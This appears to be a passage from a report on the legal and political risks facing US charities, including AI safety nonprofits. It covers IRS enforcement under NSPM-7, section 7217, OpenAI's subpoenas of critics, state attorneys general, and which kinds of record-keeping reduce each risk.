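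Bisignano had already told the Finance Committee that the IRS had "never" acted on the president's remarks about his opponents and that the remarks had "no influence" on it. Congressional Republicans argue that enforcement has been too lax. In January every Republican on the House Ways and Means Committee urged the IRS to take a more hands-on approach to nonprofits, Nonprofit Brief reports. In September the committee asked the agency to revoke the Middle East Children's Alliance's tax exemption over alleged ties to a Palestinian group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation (Mizell, 2026, *House Republicans press IRS to strip Middle East Children's Alliance*).

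The government has a legitimate interest in denying charitable status to groups that fund violence, and the IRS has long refused exemption to groups with illegal purposes. The concern is over who chooses the targets, and on what evidence. Two House Democrats introduced the PROOF Act the day after the senators' letter. The bill would amend the tax code to add protections for nonprofits under examination.

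### NSPM-7 and the criminal investigations

The wider campaign began in September 2025, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum directs agencies to investigate domestic terrorism, organised political violence and the networks that fund them. It tells the IRS to ensure that no exempt organisation is financing either, "directly or indirectly".

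Critics object to how the memorandum describes the people it targets, though its aim of stopping tax-exempt money from paying for violence is hard to object to. Walker (2026), in *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups*, points out that the memorandum lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the beliefs that drive political violence but defines none of them. Agencies can therefore decide whom the terms fit. In December 2025, then-Attorney General Pam Bondi told law enforcement to map the funders of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and pursue any tax crimes.

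It was unclear for a year whether the IRS was doing anything about this. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked in December 2025 for the agency's general instructions on carrying out NSPM-7. The IRS replied on 12 January 2026 that it had searched and found no records. Protect Democracy's complaint, filed in April, accuses it of not searching properly. (The *Post* presented this lawsuit as an attack on the use of the tax system against political opponents, but it asks only for records.)

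In November the *New York Times* reported on an internal IRS memo showing that the agency had begun at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown. According to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026), the pages the newspaper saw did not identify the subjects or show whether the investigations were ongoing. Walker adds that IRS officials had reviewed the finances of people protesting outside an immigration jail in Newark, including their Venmo payments, and had looked into organisations the administration believed were funding them.

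The memo shows that the IRS is taking part in the campaign, which makes it stronger evidence than the *Post*'s account of a plan that may never have gone beyond a draft. The memo doesn't prove that the January reply was false, since the agency may have begun the investigations later or without general instructions.

### Does section 7217 protect a charity?

Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The maximum prison sentence is five years. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the inspector general.

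The statute has several gaps. It covers only requests about particular taxpayers, so an instruction to examine "groups that fund disruptive protests" might be lawful even if everyone knew which groups it meant. It exempts the attorney general, whose department can open its own investigations. It also allows the Treasury secretary to make written requests that follow from a change in tax policy, and the senators asked Bessent whether he was relying on that exception. Under the current administration, any prosecution would be up to a Justice Department that answers to the same president, although a later administration could bring one.

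The reporting duty may be more useful than the threat of prison. An IRS official who gets an improper phone call has a legal reason to write it down, and a charity could later use that record in court.

### Are AI safety groups likely targets?

The Trump administration attacked effective altruism repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, including in the Defense Department's "Americanism, not effective altruism" post. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous".

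The officials say they worry that the movement's fears about AI will hold the country back. They believe regulation would let China catch up. Critics told *Fortune* that the attacks were meant to distract from public concern about AI and discredit it before it could turn into law. If so, the attacks have not clearly succeeded. A *Politico* poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

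No AI safety group or funder is among the targets named in the reporting on the Treasury plan, the congressional letters or the IRS memo, and there is no public report of the IRS auditing one. This is weak reassurance, because the law forbids the IRS to reveal whom it is auditing and the subjects of the four criminal investigations are unknown. Congress has shown some interest in the field under other laws. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to look at whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent.

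The movement does resemble the administration's known targets in some ways. A few rich donors fund much of it, officials already describe it as a network, and about 70 per cent of effective altruists who answered a 2024 survey leaned left. But NSPM-7 is about political violence and does not mention AI, and the AI safety super PACs supported Republicans as well as Democrats. An official who wanted to hurt the movement could also use speeches and contracts, which need no evidence and don't lead to an appeal. An investigation of a well-known AI safety funder before 2029 seems possible but unlikely, and an investigation of a small research institute seems very unlikely.

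Groups that organise protests are at greater risk than research institutes. In Revenue Ruling 75-384, which the senators cite, the IRS refused exemption to an anti-war group that urged demonstrators to break local laws, even though its protests were non-violent. An AI group that told supporters to block the doors of a company's office could lose its exemption under this ruling, and an administration that disliked the group would not need a new legal theory to revoke it. A charity is much safer if it holds only lawful demonstrations and says so in its instructions to volunteers.

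### OpenAI's subpoenas

Pressure on AI safety groups has so far come more from a company than from the tax authorities. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders who may have relevant evidence.

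Nathan Calvin, then general counsel of Encode, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted information about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. It also asked for Calvin's private messages about SB 53, a California AI bill, which Encode was sponsoring and the legislature was still debating. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked him to identify everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

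OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was secretly backing its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. The brief is a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk's money, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Both groups said Musk had never funded them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode did not look good.

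Encode refused to hand over the private messages. Someone who receives such a subpoena can object in writing, and the company that sent it must then ask a court to enforce it. By Calvin's account, OpenAI never replied to the objection, so it did not get his messages. Encode still had to pay for legal work while it was campaigning for a bill, and Johnston said that insurers had declined to cover The Midas Project because of the dispute.

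The episode shows that complying with tax law does little to protect a group from a rich opponent. Both groups could be subpoenaed without being suspected of breaking any nonprofit rule. Good records still help, because a group that can immediately show where its money came from can answer a subpoena's reasonable demands at little cost and fight the rest.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general also supervise charities. Most are elected, and many hope to become governor. They can't revoke a federal tax exemption, but they can demand documents, sue directors who misuse charitable money, and in serious cases ask a court to remove the board or close the charity. Most states also require charities to register before asking residents for donations, so a group that raises money online may answer to dozens of attorneys general.

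State attorneys general can use these powers in ways that help AI safety groups as well as hurt them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and obtained commitments on safety and the nonprofit's control before allowing it to go ahead in October 2025. Nonprofits critical of the restructuring had been urging them to step in.

Courts offer some protection when an attorney general targets critics. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order barring the Texas attorney general from enforcing a demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. The court found that he was probably retaliating for the group's reporting on Musk's social network, X. The *Bonta* decision also limits demands for donor lists. But winning such a case takes money and time that a small charity may not have.

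### Which risks matter most?

The table ranks five risks for an AI safety charity that lobbies a little and stays out of elections, with 1 being the most likely or the most damaging. The rankings are a judgement based on the record above, since nobody publishes the odds.

| Risk | Likelihood | Damage | Records that help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | 1 | 4 | A public list of funders; a dated reason for each statement made near an election |
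| Legal cost | 2 | 3 | Organised files; a written policy on keeping documents |
| A funder's withdrawal | 3 | 2 | Grant agreements, budgets and time sheets that match |
| Excise tax | 4 | 5 | Time sheets; proof that the charity recovered any money it misspent |
| Revocation | 5 | 1 | Board minutes; written approval of election-season statements; a log of corrections |

**Bad publicity** has already affected much of the field. It does little harm by itself, but it can lead to the other four. If a newspaper accuses a charity of helping Alex Bores, the charity can respond in an afternoon if it has a note, written at the time, explaining that it published its June briefing because of a legislative deadline. Without the note, it has to rely on people's memories.

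**Legal cost** ranks second because a group can incur it without having done anything wrong. If a lawyer charges $700 an hour and needs 150 hours to answer a broad subpoena or an IRS document request, the bill is $105,000, or 3.5 per cent of a $3 million budget. The lawyer will spend much of that time finding and reading documents, so a charity that keeps its lobbying, grant and election files separate will pay less. It should decide in advance how long to keep emails, and it must stop deleting them once it expects an investigation or a lawsuit, because destroying them then can be a crime.

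**A funder's withdrawal** can do nearly as much harm as revocation, and it can happen in a week. In the clearest example, large sponsors of donor-advised funds stopped letting their donors give to the Southern Poverty Law Center after the Justice Department charged it with fraud, although no court had convicted it and the IRS had not revoked its exemption. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, found that sponsors make these decisions inconsistently and often without explanation. A former general counsel of one sponsor said sponsors were protecting their own reputations.

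About a quarter of individual giving in the United States goes through donor-advised funds, and many AI safety donors use them. A charity that gets half of its $3 million budget from one such donor would lose $1.5 million if the fund's sponsor cut it off, which is fourteen times the legal bill above. Records help mostly when a funder is looking for reassurance, though they also prevent bookkeeping mistakes that would give a funder good reason to leave. Having several sources of money and six months' spending in reserve is better protection against a nervous sponsor.

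An **excise tax** is less likely because the IRS must first find a violation, and the tax is usually small. Records reduce this risk more directly than the others, because the tax depends on how much the charity spent and how quickly it corrected the breach.

Revocation would do the most damage, but even in its more active years the IRS proposed it for only a few of the charities it examined. A charity that makes a prohibited statement by mistake should take it down, recover the money spent on it, tell its board and record what it changed. The IRS closed most of the 2004 cases with warnings because they were isolated incidents, and a charity would use this record to show that its own case was also isolated. The record would also help against a politically motivated examiner, since the case might end up before a judge independent of the IRS.

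A social welfare group that funds election work, however, has more to fear from an FEC finding that it is a political committee than from losing its tax exemption. Its donors get no deduction anyway, and it could carry on as a taxable organisation. Public First Action's most valuable records are therefore those that show what share of its spending went on elections and whose money paid for that spending.
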